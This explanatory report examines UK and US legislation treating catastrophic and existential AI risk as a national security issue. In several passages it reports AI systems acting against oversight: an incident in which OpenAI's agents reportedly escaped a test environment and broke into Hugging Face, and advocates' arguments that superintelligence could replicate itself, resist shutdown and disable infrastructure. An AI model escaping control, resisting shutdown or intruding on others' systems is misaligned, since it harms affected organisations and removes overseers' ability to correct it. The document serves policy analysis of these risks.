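# Catastrophic and existential risk from advanced AI as a national security question in legislation

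## What legislators are being asked to decide

Catastrophic and existential risk from advanced AI is the possibility that highly capable AI systems will kill very large numbers of people or take away humanity's power to decide its own future. Some legislators, scientists and campaigners regard this as a threat to national security and want the law to treat it as one. By December 2026, members of the UK Parliament and the US Congress had introduced bills to ban the most powerful kind of AI, and others had proposed legal powers to switch off dangerous systems. None of these proposals had become law. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, had told a committee of MPs that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out this principle as the basis for an international agreement.

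### The terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Superintelligence (also artificial superintelligence, or ASI) means AI that exceeds human ability across most fields. Some definitions are stricter. The House of Lords Library, briefing peers for a debate in January 2026, described it as "a hypothetical future AI that could outcompete humans in all cognitive tasks". The bills use other wordings, and the choice matters because the definition determines which systems a ban would cover.

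Loss of control is a situation in which an AI system acts outside human direction and people cannot readily stop or correct it. The Library, drawing on a 2025 international scientific review, distinguishes a passive form from an active one. In the passive form, people stop supervising the system properly, perhaps because it decides too fast for them to follow, they trust it too much, or their competitors have already automated the same work. In the active form, the system itself undermines human control. Someone may have built it to resist interference, or its goals may differ from those its developers intended, which researchers call misalignment. A ban on superintelligence would do little about the passive form, which can occur with ordinary software.

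Catastrophic risk is the risk of very large-scale harm, which statutes usually define by a number of deaths or a monetary amount of damage. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of humanity permanently losing control of its future. If AI agents cut off a country's electricity for two months in winter and 20,000 people died before engineers restored it, that would be a catastrophe, but the country could rebuild. If the agents instead kept control of the grid, then took over the banks and the weapons, and no government anywhere could ever take them back, the disaster would be existential even if far fewer people died, because nobody could recover from it.

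### Three judgements in one vote

A vote for one of these bills commits a legislator to three judgements: that the danger is real enough to act on, that it is a matter of national security, and that the powers in the bill are the right response. The first judgement does not imply the other two, although people often argue as though it did.

The Lords Library found that experts disagree about when, if ever, active loss of control would become a significant risk. In November 2026, Burnham told MPs that the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models, believes but is not certain that AI capabilities could outpace people's ability to oversee them, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). President Donald Trump has called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", as quoted in WLRN's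 *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* Governments prepare for many things that will probably never happen, so legislators need not think the disaster likely in order to act. They do have to decide how likely it must be to justify acting, and what evidence would be enough.

Whether the danger from advanced AI is a national security matter is partly a question of fact and partly one of law. National security means protecting a state, its institutions and its people from grave threats, but it is also a legal category that gives the government special powers. Someone could accept that advanced AI is dangerous and still prefer to treat it as a product safety problem, with a regulator and published standards. British ministers have moved some way towards treating it as a security problem. In October 2025 a peer asked which powers they were considering over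 superintelligent AI that threatened national security, and the minister replied that the possibility of such AI "must be taken seriously" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). A year later the minister for AI told the Commons that increasingly autonomous systems were creating new risks for national security (Narayan, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). Governments that treat AI as a security matter can still pursue different policies. Trump also considers it a security priority, but his aim is to develop it before China does.

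Legislators must also decide which powers to create. They have proposed incident reports, independent audits, federal approval before release, emergency shutdown orders and outright prohibition. The UK government takes the danger seriously and accepts that it bears on national security, but rejects a ban on superintelligence. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham in September 2026 to support a ban, and that the government answered that it was not the right approach. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that ministers were "exploring" narrower measures against national security risks.

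### What a legislature can do

Legislators' mildest tool is debate. Ben Lake, an MP for the Welsh party Plaid Cymru, secured one for 19 November 2026, in which he planned to call for binding rules on the most powerful systems. Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, described it as the first on the subject in the Commons chamber, though MPs had discussed AI safety the previous December in Westminster Hall, the Commons' secondary debating room. A debate like this changes no law, but it obliges a minister to state a public position that others can quote later.

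Committees can do more because they take evidence, question ministers and publish recommendations. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both Houses, has called for a new AI bill. Ministers normally reply to such a report but need not follow its recommendations.

A bill becomes law once it passes both Houses and receives royal assent, and its prospects at Westminster depend heavily on who introduces it. Ministers control most of the Commons timetable and usually command a majority, so a government bill generally passes. The government introduced one such bill, the *Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*, on 12 November 2025 to strengthen the cyber defences of essential services such as electricity, water and health. There is no government bill on AI itself. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for "the handful of companies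 developing the most powerful AI models", and the government repeated the promise that July in the King's Speech, which set out its programme. By December 2025 the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, was talking about action in specific areas instead of one large bill. According to the Mondaq commentary, another King's Speech is unlikely before late 2027.

The Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill would ban superintelligent AI and let the government monitor and restrict "precursors", meaning the resources, skills or research aims that ministers might treat as steps towards it. ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence, drafted the bill. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it as a private member's bill, which is one brought by a legislator who is not a minister. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* explains that such bills very rarely become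 law, mainly for lack of parliamentary time. Members often use them to put pressure on ministers, and Sobel's has drawn a public refusal.

An amendment lets a legislator attach a proposal to a bill that is already moving. Sobel also tried this in May 2026, when he proposed adding a "kill switch" to the cyber bill so that a minister could shut down data centres or AI systems that threatened lives, essential services or national security. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reported that 11 MPs supported the proposal but the government did not. TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents* recounts that Lord Clement-Jones proposed a kill switch in the Lords and that ministers rejected it, saying Britain cannot simply turn AI off.

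Then in October the government used the same device to table a new clause on AI. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, objected that the clause would let ministers inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world, and that it arrived at the last stage for substantial changes, which left about one day for scrutiny. Her complaint about timing is fair whatever the merits of the clause, because the speed that makes amendments attractive also leaves less time to read them. Miller, in *Cyber security*, has the opposite concern, that the clause does too little. He writes that the AI clause in the bill as MPs later debated it lets the government gather information after an incident caused by a "loss of oversight or control", while companies would report near misses voluntarily, if at all.

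Every bill in the US Congress needs a member of the House or Senate to sponsor it, as there is no separate category for government bills. Most bills die in committee, so sponsors try to attach their proposals to one that is going to pass anyway. Their favourite is the National Defense Authorization Act, the yearly law that authorises military programmes. In November 2026, members of both parties were pressing to add limits on AI chip exports to the fiscal year 2027 version, with support from both parties' leaders in the House (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Those limits concern China's access to computing power and would not stop an American company from losing control of an AI system at home.

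An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch that takes effect without a vote. The president can use only powers that the Constitution or Congress has already granted, and a successor can revoke the order with a signature. In June 2026 Trump signed one that created a process for developers to share frontier models with the government before release, and ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* stresses that the process is voluntary. A statute can compel companies, create crimes and set up new departments, and it stays in force until a legislature repeals it or a court strikes it down. British ministers can also do some things without new legislation. Narayan's October statement announced a specialist team for major incidents involving AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own.

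### From Bletchley to the midterm elections

In November 2023 the UK hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The countries that attended signed a declaration listing "unintended issues of control" among the risks, and the UK's Conservative government launched the AI Safety Institute. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, participants reaffirmed the commitments to safety. The third, in Paris in February 2025, focused on inclusion and sustainability, and the UK's new Labour government declined to sign its communiqué. That same month the government renamed the institute the AI Security Institute, to "reflect its focus on serious AI risks with security implications". In October 2025 the head of MI5, the domestic security service, included AI systems that might evade human control in his annual threat update, though he said he was "not forecasting Hollywood movie scenarios".

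Many bills followed in the summer of 2026, and they gained momentum from a July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into another technology company, Hugging Face. Two House members, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. WLRN gives the same date for the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill on audits and emergency orders, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) places it in June. Sobel presented his ban on 8 September. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) already treated the British and American proposals as one movement that day. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the American ban in the Senate on 23 September, and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in the House the next day.

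In the midterm elections of 3 November 2026 the Democrats won both houses of Congress, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Crowell & Moring cite an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. The ban may still fail. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described it as unlikely to pass the Republican Congress, and although that Congress is ending, Trump keeps his veto. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each house, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if all of them vote, and the Democrats fall short in both. Any bill that the present Congress has not passed when it ends in January 2027 also lapses, and its sponsors must start again. Lau and colleagues report that Lori Trahan, who co-wrote the FRONTIER Act, is already rewriting it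 and may go ahead without her Republican partner.

### Where the measures stand

The table gives the position on 4 December 2026. It leaves out the laws of American states and bills that have been announced but not introduced. Sanders and Casar introduced their ban almost three weeks after publicising it on 3 September, but Representative Ro Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act was still only a plan when Crowell & Moring wrote in mid-November. The table includes one law already in force, the EU AI Act, whose Article 55 TechRadar contrasts with the kill-switch proposals. The committee stages of the American ban come from The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, and the summary of Sobel's bill follows Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026).

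| Measure | Country | Type | What it would do | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill | UK | Private member's bill | Ban superintelligence; monitor and restrict precursors | Introduced 8 September 2026, with second reading set for 13 November; no government support; not law |
| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | UK | Government bill | Tighten cyber rules for essential services and data centres; cover some AI-agent incidents | Pending; not passed by 30 November, with a further government amendment to come |
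| Kill-switch proposals for the cyber bill | UK | Amendments | Let ministers shut down dangerous AI systems or data centres | Rejected by the government |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493, H.R. 10538) | US | Bill in both houses | Ban superintelligence; pause advanced AI development; create a Department of AI | Pending, in committee in both houses |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | US | House bill | Require audits and incident reports; allow emergency orders against imminent catastrophic risk | Pending; under revision |
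| AI Kill Switch Act | US | House bill | Make developers keep a means of shutdown; let the Homeland Security secretary order its use | Pending |
| Chip export limits in the 2027 defence act | US | Proposed additions to a defence authorisation act | Restrict China's access to advanced AI chips | Under negotiation |
| Order on sharing frontier models | US | Executive order | Set up voluntary sharing with the government before release | Signed June 2026 |
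| AI Act, Article 55 | EU | Statute | Make developers of the riskiest general-purpose models assess and reduce risks and report serious incidents | Enacted |

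## The argument that uncontrolled AI is a national security threat

### National security in law

British ministers hold many powers that they may use only for the sake of national security, yet Parliament has deliberately left the term undefined in most cases. The UK government's policy statement *National Security and Investment Act 2021*, last updated in May 2024, explains that an open term keeps the powers "sufficiently flexible to protect the nation". Under the Act, ministers can examine the purchase of a company or asset that may endanger national security, and can attach conditions to the deal, block it or unwind it. One example in the statement is an investor buying 49% of a British AI start-up. The power applies when control changes hands, so it would be little use to a minister worried about a model that a company had built for itself.

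American law is less uniform. The Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980, which governs secret evidence in criminal trials, defines national security as the national defence and foreign relations of the United States. In 2007 Congress told the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) to read the term as including homeland security and critical infrastructure, but set no outer limit. CFIUS also deliberately avoided defining the term, according to *National Security & Investment Act (updated)*, a guide by the law firm Shoosmiths. An AI system that disabled a power grid would fit the 2007 wording more easily than the 1980 definition.

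The leading British case is *Secretary of State for the Home Department v. Rehman (AP)* (2001), decided by the House of Lords, then the country's highest court. Shafiq ur Rehman, a Pakistani minister of religion working in Oldham, applied to stay in Britain permanently. In 1998 the Home Secretary refused and proposed to deport him because MI5 believed he was supporting an armed Islamist group in the Indian subcontinent, though it thought he and his followers were unlikely to commit violence in Britain. Rehman won his appeal to the Special Immigration Appeals Commission, a tribunal that hears some evidence in secret. The commission found the allegations unproved. It also held that a person offends against national security only through violent activity targeted at the United Kingdom, its system of government or its people, or at a foreign government likely to take reprisals.

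The Lords rejected that definition. Lord Hoffmann wrote that national security is "the security of the United Kingdom and its people". Lord Slynn held that a threat need not be direct or immediate, as long as there is a real possibility of harm. Rehman's barrister had proposed a much narrower test, which a group of international lawyers approved at Johannesburg in 1995. It would let a state invoke national security only to protect its existence or territory against force or the threat of force, or to protect its capacity to respond to either. A computer system that had escaped its makers' control might well fall outside the Johannesburg test, but the Lords' wording could cover it. However, the judges had terrorists in mind and did not have to decide whether a danger with no hostile person behind it would count.

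They also said that judges decide what the words "national security" mean, while ministers decide whether a particular thing is in the interests of national security, because that is a matter of policy. Lord Hoffmann illustrated this with an older case in which anti-nuclear protesters, convicted of conspiring to enter an RAF base, wanted the court to consider whether Britain would be safer without nuclear bombers, and the court refused. By the same reasoning, a judge would probably not overrule a minister on whether superintelligence threatens the country. Campaigners therefore have little to gain from litigation and have to persuade the government or Parliament.

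Lord Hoffmann listed three limits to this deference: the minister's opinion must have a factual basis in evidence, it must be one that a reasonable minister could hold, and it cannot override certain rights, such as the right not to be deported to face torture. Another limit matters more for AI, which is that the courts defer to ministers only when they are using powers Parliament has already given them. Calling superintelligence a national security threat therefore does not by itself entitle anyone to close a laboratory.

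### The argument in five steps

Des Browne, a former defence secretary, compares superintelligence with nuclear war in *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, which he wrote for the defence think tank RUSI as he retired from the Lords. Alex Sobel, the MP behind the UK ban bill, argues for it in *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, an article in the political magazine The House. Andrea Miotti, the founder of ControlAI, warned radio listeners and readers of systems that "could overpower governments and their national security institutions" (*Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*). They emphasise different points but share roughly the following reasoning.

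1. Companies may build superintelligence soon.
2. They may be unable to control it once it exists.
3. A system that nobody controls could disable the armed forces, the government or the infrastructure that keeps people alive.
4. A danger of that size is a threat to national security even if no hostile state or terrorist is behind it.
5. The state should therefore use its security powers, or acquire new ones, to prevent it.

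Advocates often claim more than this. Browne writes that there is no technical means in sight of controlling AI more intelligent than people, and Sobel writes that nobody will control a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods. The argument doesn't require such confidence, since a state can reasonably guard against things that only may happen. But under the more cautious wording, a legislator can find every step plausible and still think the disaster unlikely. For example, someone who gives even odds that companies will soon build superintelligence, even odds that they would then lose control of it, and even odds that it could then disable a state should put the whole sequence at one in eight. These numbers are invented; a later section covers real estimates.

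Browne says that a superintelligent system, unlike a nuclear weapon, could improve itself, replicate itself and resist being shut down. A system that had copied itself onto computers in several countries would survive the closure of any one data centre. If it were also better than human engineers at finding software flaws, it could disable a country without robots or soldiers by entering the networks that run power stations, payments or military communications faster than people could repair them.

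Sobel's main evidence is the July incident in which OpenAI's systems escaped a test environment, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face. The incident is good evidence that a leading developer can temporarily lose control of its systems. But the argument also depends on a system being able to hold out against a government determined to stop it, and the incident is much weaker evidence for that.

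### Is the danger too speculative?

Nobody has built a superintelligence, so critics can fairly call the threat conjecture. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a study of whether the US federal government could detect and respond to AI threats, gives the usual reply that a threat only has to be plausible, not certain, to justify emergency planning.

The judgment in Rehman's case gives the reply some legal support. Lord Hoffmann thought the question was how great the future risk was, and that it was a mistake to ask whether the government had proved each allegation to a fixed standard. The answer depended on the probability of harm, the importance of the security interest at stake and the consequences for the man facing deportation. On that approach, an improbable disaster can justify action if it would be bad enough. Lord Slynn added that ministers may take precautions before the harm begins.

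Yet he also required material from which a minister could reasonably and proportionately conclude that there was a real possibility of harm, so a frightening story without such material would not be enough. Rehman stood to lose his home in Britain, a serious loss for one family, but a ban on superintelligence would close off a line of research for everybody. The monitoring needed to enforce such a ban could also reach people who had no intention of building superintelligence. It seems right to ask for stronger evidence before prohibiting a technology than before testing it or writing an emergency plan.

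Browne compares superintelligence to the first atomic test in 1945. Some of the scientists feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and they went ahead after calculating that this was extraordinarily unlikely. Browne argues that AI scientists have done nothing equivalent and are warning of danger instead. This is a fair criticism of anyone who claims that superintelligence is safe, but it is weaker as proof that superintelligence is dangerous. The physicists could put a bound on the risk because they had a theory of the reaction. Nobody has such a theory for superintelligence, so nobody can calculate that the risk is high either.

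AlgorithmWatch's *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* argues that talk of extinction has drawn attention away from harms that are already proven. Its evidence is that American and European policy documents from 2016 and 2021 did not list societal collapse among the risks of AI, but by September 2023 the president of the European Commission was repeating the language of existential risk. The emphasis did change, but this is little evidence for or against the danger itself, because a company can exploit a warning whether or not it is true.

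### Threats without an enemy

A critic may reasonably doubt that armies and intelligence services are the right institutions to deal with a malfunctioning program. They exist largely to deal with opponents, which a state can deter, bargain with or punish because they have aims. A malfunctioning program has no territory to lose and nobody to negotiate for it.

Browne and Sobel both answer that superintelligence would be an opponent. Browne writes that a nuclear weapon is "ultimately an instrument rather than an agent", while a superintelligent system would be a threat actor. Sobel says the same of a system that no country could possess and wield. Their reply depends on whether the machine would keep working against the people trying to stop it, not on whether it hates anyone. This covers active loss of control but not the passive form, in which people gradually stop supervising, because that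 involves no opponent and looks more like an industrial accident.

Another argument is that a threat to everyone is also a threat to Britain, because no country would survive the end of the world. Sears (2020), in *Existential security*, argues that dangers to human survival belong under security because security has always meant protecting something from threats to its survival, and humanity can be the thing protected. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, distinguishes national security, which protects a state, from existential security, which guards against the collapse of advanced civilisation. He notes that the two are often intertwined, since a failure to protect civilisation would also defeat the central purpose of national security.

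British law gives this view partial support. The Security Service Act 1989 gives MI5 the task of protecting national security, "in particular" against espionage, terrorism, sabotage, foreign agents and attempts to overthrow parliamentary democracy. Every threat on the list comes from people, although the words "in particular" leave room for others. The UK government says in its statement on investment that a British buyer with poor information security could create a national security risk. Such a buyer means no harm, but its carelessness is dangerous mainly because someone else might exploit it.

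A better test is to look at large dangers that have no enemy behind them and see how governments treat them.

A pandemic comes closest to having full security status. The British government's 2010 National Security Strategy put an influenza pandemic in the top tier of risks, with terrorism and cyber attack. But when Covid-19 arrived in 2020, ministers used public health law rather than security law to close businesses and confine people to their homes.

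The law treats nuclear accidents more strictly but uses less security language. Under the Energy Act 2013, the Office for Nuclear Regulation has separate responsibilities for nuclear safety, which covers accidents, and nuclear security, which covers theft and sabotage. A company needs a licence to run a reactor, and the regulator can order it to shut the reactor down. Parliament created these severe powers over private businesses without treating accidents as hostile acts.

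The gap between how people describe a threat and how the law treats it is widest for climate change. As *PLAN E* recounts, the Pacific Islands Forum called climate change the "single greatest threat" in its Boe Declaration on regional security, and David Attenborough told the UN Security Council that it posed unprecedented security threats. For a low-lying island state, this language is close to literal, because the state could lose its territory to the sea. Britain nonetheless cuts its emissions through carbon budgets under the Climate Change Act 2008, an ordinary statute with no emergency powers. *PLAN E* also suggests that people often use the language of threat to describe what they are living through, without wanting the security services involved.

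In all three cases the danger was large enough to appear in strategies and speeches, but it was handled mostly through ordinary law. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004, the main British statute on emergencies, lists serious damage to human welfare or the environment as one sort of emergency, and war or terrorism that threatens the country's security as another. So the claim that a danger needs no enemy to count as a security threat is defensible, but it supports less than its advocates want. It justifies putting superintelligence on the list of national risks, but does not show that security powers are the right remedy.

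An actively uncontrolled AI system might respond to the people fighting it, unlike a pandemic, a reactor or a warming climate. A virus evolves, but it cannot learn what the government plans to do. If superintelligent systems would behave as Browne and Sobel expect, the analogy with an enemy fits them better than it fits the other three dangers.

### Would ordinary regulation do?

Governments routinely regulate dangerous products. A drug company must prove that a medicine is safe before selling it, and a regulator must certify an aircraft before it can carry passengers. Many proposals for AI are similar. In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) point to President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order, which required developers of the largest models to report how they trained them and the results of their safety tests. Drug and aircraft manufacturers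 already do similar things without being treated as security threats. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think that a stricter system, in which the state registered, monitored and controlled every AI model above a certain level of capability, would probably need politicians to establish AI as a security problem first.

By that measure, most of the audit and reporting requirements now before legislators are ordinary regulation, unlike Sobel's ban, which includes monitoring of precursors.

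The European Union has gone furthest with the product approach. Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, analysed official policy texts from 2023 to 2025 and concluded that the EU treats AI as a product to certify, the United States as a system to optimise and China as social infrastructure. Officials in all three use words such as "safety" and "risk" to mean different things. If that is right, an agreement among them to treat superintelligence as a security threat might hide much disagreement about its terms.

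Supporters of a ban reply that product law applies too late. It usually takes effect when a company puts a product on the market, but a superintelligence could do damage from inside the laboratory. The break-in at Hugging Face supports this argument, because the systems responsible were still being tested. Browne adds that the AI Security Institute can examine models only with the companies' consent and could not defend the country against a superintelligent system.

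These gaps are real, but they are arguments for earlier, compulsory oversight, which a civilian regulator could provide. Nuclear licensing starts long before a reactor produces electricity. A legislature could likewise require a licence before anyone trained a model above a certain size, and let the regulator refuse one. Security institutions have an advantage in narrower circumstances: when the government must act within hours, when the evidence comes from secret intelligence, or when the developer is abroad and will not cooperate. The case for security powers is strongest in these cases, and it supports an emergency power more readily than a whole system of control.

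### How far the category can stretch

If a national security threat needs no enemy and the harm need only be possible, it is hard to see what the term would exclude. A shortage of doctors or a failed harvest could cost many lives, so either could qualify. Ministers may be tempted to use such a flexible category for purposes that Parliament never considered.

Shoosmiths' *The NSI Act 2021* describes a risk that Britain's National Security and Investment Act, which requires companies in 17 sectors to notify the government of certain deals, will become a tool of industrial policy. The government can block a deal or impose conditions on it by issuing a final order. Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026) counts 17 final orders in 2024–25, up from five the year before. The increase might mean that ministers have stretched the meaning of national security, or only that they faced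 a larger number of risky deals.

Shoosmiths gives three reasons why the government's discretion over national security is limited: the term takes meaning from its context, the courts can review decisions, and Britain has obligations to foreign investors under international agreements. Lord Slynn also said in Rehman's case that a minister cannot use national security to justify deporting someone for whatever reason they like. But even the courts have treated the concept as a shifting one, and *The Secretary Of State For The Home Department v Shafiq Ur Rehman*, a note on the earlier Court of Appeal ruling, calls it "a protean one".

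All these restraints operate after a minister has acted, and sometimes on evidence that the person affected cannot see. Legislators who fear overreach can limit a power in advance by writing its trigger into the statute, for instance as a level of expected deaths or damage, rather than relying on the words "national security" alone. That would answer the objection that the term can be stretched better than any assurance from ministers that they will be sensible.

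### Securitisation theory

In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the political science theory of securitisation, the process by which people come to accept an issue as a security threat. In their account, this happens when someone presents the issue as an existential threat to something valuable, urgent enough to justify breaking the normal rules, and an audience accepts the claim.

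Sobel's article fits the pattern closely. He is the "securitising actor", the person making the claim. He wants to protect Britain and the rest of humanity (the "referent object") from superintelligence (the threat), and the exceptional measure he proposes is a prohibition. His audience is the government and Parliament. So far he has partly persuaded them, since ministers now discuss uncontrolled AI in terms of national security but still refuse the prohibition.

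The theory explains how a danger comes to be accepted as a threat, but it doesn't help anyone deciding how to vote judge whether the danger is real. A politician can securitise a false alarm, and a catastrophe can happen that nobody had called a security matter. The fact that Sobel has made a "securitising move" therefore neither supports nor weakens the first three steps of his argument.

Securitization theory is more useful as a warning about consequences. Hobson and Corry (2023) recall in *Existential security* that Wæver developed the theory partly in answer to scholars who wanted to widen security to cover the environment, poverty and gender equality. He thought they had not considered how treating those subjects as security issues would divide people into "us" and "them". His concern applies to AI with little adjustment.

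Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells applied the theory to 25 American texts from government bodies, scientific organisations and the press, and counted how often particular themes appeared. They found two ways of talking about AI as a security matter. Some texts describe a threat, with an adversary, urgency and a call for extraordinary measures. Others describe a risk, meaning conditions that could lead to harm and should be managed by governments through prevention and regulation. In the 2019 report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Congress and the president, militarisation accounted for 10.67% of the coded passages and regulation for 3.34%. In Biden's 2023 order, militarisation accounted for 1.60% and regulation for 20.32%. The commission's report mentioned China 696 times. The percentages are more useful as an illustration of the difference than as a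 measure of it, because the sample is small, the researchers chose the texts, and all of them predate the events of 2026.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells prefer the language of risk because it leads towards normal regulation and lasting cooperation. Hobson and Corry are less sure that it is the milder option. A threat is specific and can in principle end, whereas risks are everywhere and never quite disappear, so a government that applies security methods to risks may have no natural point at which to stop. Both pairs of researchers cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who has considered mass surveillance as a way to prevent anyone from developing a catastrophically destructive technology. Sobel's bill proposes nothing close to mass surveillance, but its power to monitor precursors raises, on a smaller scale, the same question of how early in the chain of research the state should start watching.

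The two papers also bear on whether treating a danger to all countries as a national security threat can help address it. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells cite later work by the political scientist Nathan Sears, from 2023, which found that efforts to unite the great powers against threats to humanity tended to fail when each power put its own security first. They do not think this is inevitable. When a state makes AI developers on its territory guard against the design of biological weapons, it protects foreigners as well as its own citizens. They also point out that states began to dismantle their biological weapons programmes for national reasons and negotiated a treaty afterwards. A government has reason to cooperate with its rivals if it is worried about losing control of AI, but not if it is worried about losing a race to them.

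### What the label brings and what it costs

An issue that becomes a matter of national security tends to get more money, faster decisions and people with greater authority. According to an opinion article in The Jakarta Post about the British debate, policymakers become more willing to impose restrictions despite the economic cost and are less persuaded by voluntary promises, while companies used to dealing with technology ministries have to deal with defence officials and heads of government. This is a considerable gain for campaigners whose warnings technology departments have acknowledged for years without acting on them.

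The money may not fund what the campaigner hoped it would. In 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to speed up advanced AI development, which is nearly the opposite of what Browne and Sobel want.

The best example of speed and authority comes from the United States. On 12 June 2026 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered the AI company Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* reports that the letter came three days after the launch of Fable 5, and that Anthropic suspended access for all customers to avoid difficulties in complying. Lutnick relied on existing export controls and cited technologies "essential to the national security of the United States", a phrase from the Export Control Reform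 Act of 2018. Legislatures seldom pass a new law as quickly as he acted. The restriction did not last. Leicht's *Locked Down* reports that officials accepted the release of Fable 5 after rounds of negotiation in which Anthropic explained how its filters blocked dangerous requests.

The same episode shows the drawbacks of the national security label. According to RUSI, the cause was a disagreement over a possible jailbreak, a way to get round a model's safeguards, that adversaries might exploit. The government was worried about who would use the models and was not responding to a system that had escaped human control. *AI security has finally become an AI safety concern*, a post on the forum LessWrong, warns that a national security lens will concentrate attention on hostile states stealing or misusing AI, leaving less for weaknesses in the systems themselves. If that happens, people who sought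 the label because they feared loss of control will have helped to build institutions that look mainly for foreign enemies.

Secrecy is another drawback. The White House's executive order on the voluntary sharing of frontier models, published ten days before the letter, uses a classified threshold to determine which models it covers. RUSI contrasts this with the EU, whose AI Office can also demand access to models, but under published articles of a statute. A company can read those articles and challenge how officials apply them, but neither companies nor outside scientists can easily challenge a threshold they are not allowed to see. This is a problem for the campaigners' argument, because outside scientists need to be able to test its factual claims.

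Secrecy also gives officials more discretion. In an earlier essay, *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*, Leicht warned that a government can dismiss outside experts by saying they do not know what the secret systems can do, and can remove decisions about risks and benefits from democratic oversight by calling them security matters. He thought the change would be hard to reverse once agencies had budgets and companies had defence contracts to protect. He also expected new safety risks if competition between companies became competition between armed forces. At the time, he argued that governments might still leave AI mainly in civilian hands.

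By the time he wrote *Locked Down*, after the break-in at Hugging Face, Leicht had stopped believing that. He now thinks that the risks are real and that governments will take control whatever their critics say. He does not think the American officials involved are malicious. He describes them as intervening in response to visible dangers, then partly withdrawing each intervention after complaints, but usually leaving some of it in place. The National Security Agency, an intelligence service, helps decide which models the executive order covers. Once officials have several weeks to look at a model before release, Leicht expects them to discover that they can delay it by taking longer over the tests.

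His remedy is to divide the power. He wants civilian agencies to keep a role beside the intelligence services, and independent evaluators to test models so that expertise does not sit only inside government. He also wants Congress to pass at least a minimal law soon, because after the attacks of 11 September 2001 it passed the PATRIOT Act in a hurry and gave the executive broad new powers. A legislature that writes its AI law before an emergency has time to decide who may use a security power, on what evidence and for how long.

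## National security as a reason to build advanced AI first

Many American officials also call advanced AI a national security issue, but the threat they mean is China building it first. If they are right, the remedies are speed, secrecy and export control, and a ban on superintelligence would come close to conceding the lead to China. American policy has mostly followed this view since 2024, though several official documents also include measures that people worried about losing control of AI would want.

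### American policy from 2024 to 2026

President Biden issued the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* on 24 October 2024. Its full title also includes the aims of using AI "to Fulfill National Security Objectives" and fostering its "Safety, Security, and Trustworthiness". CSIS's *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained* notes that Biden's 2023 executive order on safe AI required the memorandum, which is nearly 40 pages long. His officials evidently thought leadership and safety belonged together. They told the intelligence agencies to help protect American developers from foreign spies, and asked the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute to test frontier models with the companies' consent.

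Less than a month later, on 19 November, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made 32 recommendations in its annual report. The top one was a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI). As quoted by MeriTalk, the commission defines AGI as systems that are at least as good as people in all cognitive domains and would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task". Such systems are very close to what the ban bills would prohibit. The recommendation was not binding, but Axios (2025) found a broad appetite in both parties for outcompeting China and little for regulating the industry.

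The original Manhattan Project is an awkward precedent for racing to build advanced AI first. The United States began it because it feared Germany would get an atomic bomb first, but Germany had dropped any serious attempt to build one by 1942. Spies inside the project passed much of the design to the Soviet Union, which tested its own bomb in 1949. A country that can't see its rival's progress may race when the rival isn't competing, and it may still lose its lead to espionage.

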